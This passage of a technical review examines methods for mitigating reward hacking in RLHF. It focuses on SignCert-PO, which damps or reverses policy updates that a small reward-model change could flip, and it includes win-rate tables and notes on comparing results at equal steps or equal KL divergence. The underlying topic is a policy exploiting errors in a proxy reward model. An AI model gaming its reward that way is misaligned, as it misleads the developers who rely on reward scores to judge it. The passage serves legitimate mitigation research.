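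More direct evidence about the reward model comes from summaries of Reddit posts, where stronger gradient regularisation lowered the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses, at times to below its starting value. But this loss depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as the ranking. A reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly has a loss of 1.26 if every gap is 5 and 0.60 if every gap is 0.5. The policy may therefore have moved to responses on which the reward model is less overconfident, rather than ones it ranks better. Measuring ranking accuracy on the same pairs would show which happened.

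### Weakening uncertain updates

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure ranking accuracy. They also study another kind of sensitivity, how easily a small change to the reward model would reverse an update. They use Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. An update makes a response more probable if its advantage A is positive and less probable if A is negative.

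Their method, SignCert-PO, considers changes to the weights of the reward model's final layer. The smallest change that could flip the sign of A is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the response's hidden state and h̄ is the group average. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. It sets ε so that a chosen share of the batch, between 10% and 50%, has Δ below ε. Those responses get a negative weight, which reverses their updates. With ε = 0.2, an advantage of 2 at a distance of 4 has Δ = 0.5 and shrinks to 1.2. An advantage of 0.3 at a distance of 3 has Δ = 0.1 and becomes −0.3.

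In practice, the size of the advantage mattered most because the distances varied little, so SignCert-PO mainly weakens or reverses updates for responses that score close to the group average. A confident error with a large advantage can therefore keep most of its weight. Saturation instead shrinks the differences among the highest scores. The theory gives a reason to distrust small gaps, and the measurements support it, since the proxy and the gold model agreed on the sign more often when Δ was larger.

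The researchers compared policies after a fixed number of steps, using win rates against human-written reference responses.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning (%) | Dr.GRPO (%) | SignCert-PO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
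| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

Most of the 39-point difference for Pythia 1B comes from Dr.GRPO training past its peak. At their best checkpoints, Dr.GRPO reached 55.8% and SignCert-PO 62.1%. Weighting responses only by the size of their advantage gave 54.3% at the end of training, so the hidden-state distances contributed less of the improvement.

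The KL penalty may also have been poorly tuned for Dr.GRPO. Ono and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1 but nothing in between. Ackermann and colleagues searched between 0.03 and 0.08 for the same model and task, and standard GRPO reached 62.2%. But they also trained their reward model on more than twice as many comparisons, which could explain the difference. When Ono and colleagues used five times as many comparisons as before, their Dr.GRPO run reached 63.3%.

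SignCert-PO did not replace the KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, gold reward collapsed under both methods.

Plots against KL divergence give stronger evidence that SignCert-PO does more than slow training. At every divergence measured for Pythia 1B, the proxy ranked the policy's responses more accurately under SignCert-PO than under Dr.GRPO. Its accuracy stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO but fell towards 50% under Dr.GRPO. SignCert-PO's gold reward also peaked higher than Dr.GRPO's at any KL coefficient tested.

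However, keeping the policy where the proxy is accurate does not guarantee a better policy. With ε set so that 10% of updates reversed, the proxy's average accuracy during training rose from 52.9% to 60.6%, but the final win rate was 20.3%, no better than Dr.GRPO's. The win rate was highest when 40% of updates reversed. At 50%, accuracy rose further, to 64.6%, but the win rate fell to 53.4%.

### Equal steps and equal divergence

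Smaller score gaps can look safer or worse depending on when training stops. In the three-response example, halving the scores makes an idealised optimiser take twice as long to follow the same path. Halving therefore looks slightly harmful early in training and very protective later, although the peak is the same. The results of flatness studies also depend on what the researchers held equal.

| Comparison | Held equal | Result |
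|---|---|---|
| Reward variance in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* | Epochs | Higher variance gives faster early gains |
| Accuracy in the same study | Gold reward | More accurate reward models need less KL divergence |
| Reference resets, Ackermann and colleagues | KL divergence | Higher gold reward for Pythia 1B |
| Gradient regularisation, Ackermann and colleagues | Early stopping | Higher win rate than with a KL penalty |
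| SignCert-PO's main results, Ono and colleagues | Training steps | Higher win rate in five of six settings |
| SignCert-PO's proxy accuracy, Ono and colleagues | KL divergence | Higher accuracy for Pythia 1B |

The two lines of research mostly describe different stages of training. Low reward variance at the start makes the policy learn slowly from correct and incorrect scores alike. A flat objective late in training, after the score has risen, may mean the policy has avoided sharp errors. A developer could therefore want high variance at the start and a flat maximum at the end.

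Gradient regularisation and SignCert-PO leave the reward model's scores unchanged and alter how the policy responds to them, so their success is not evidence for compressing scores during reward-model training. Training with ties does compress scores, by bringing those of acceptable responses closer together. This lowers reward variance for a policy that already produces mostly acceptable responses, which helps if the gaps between those scores were errors but loses information if they were real differences in quality.
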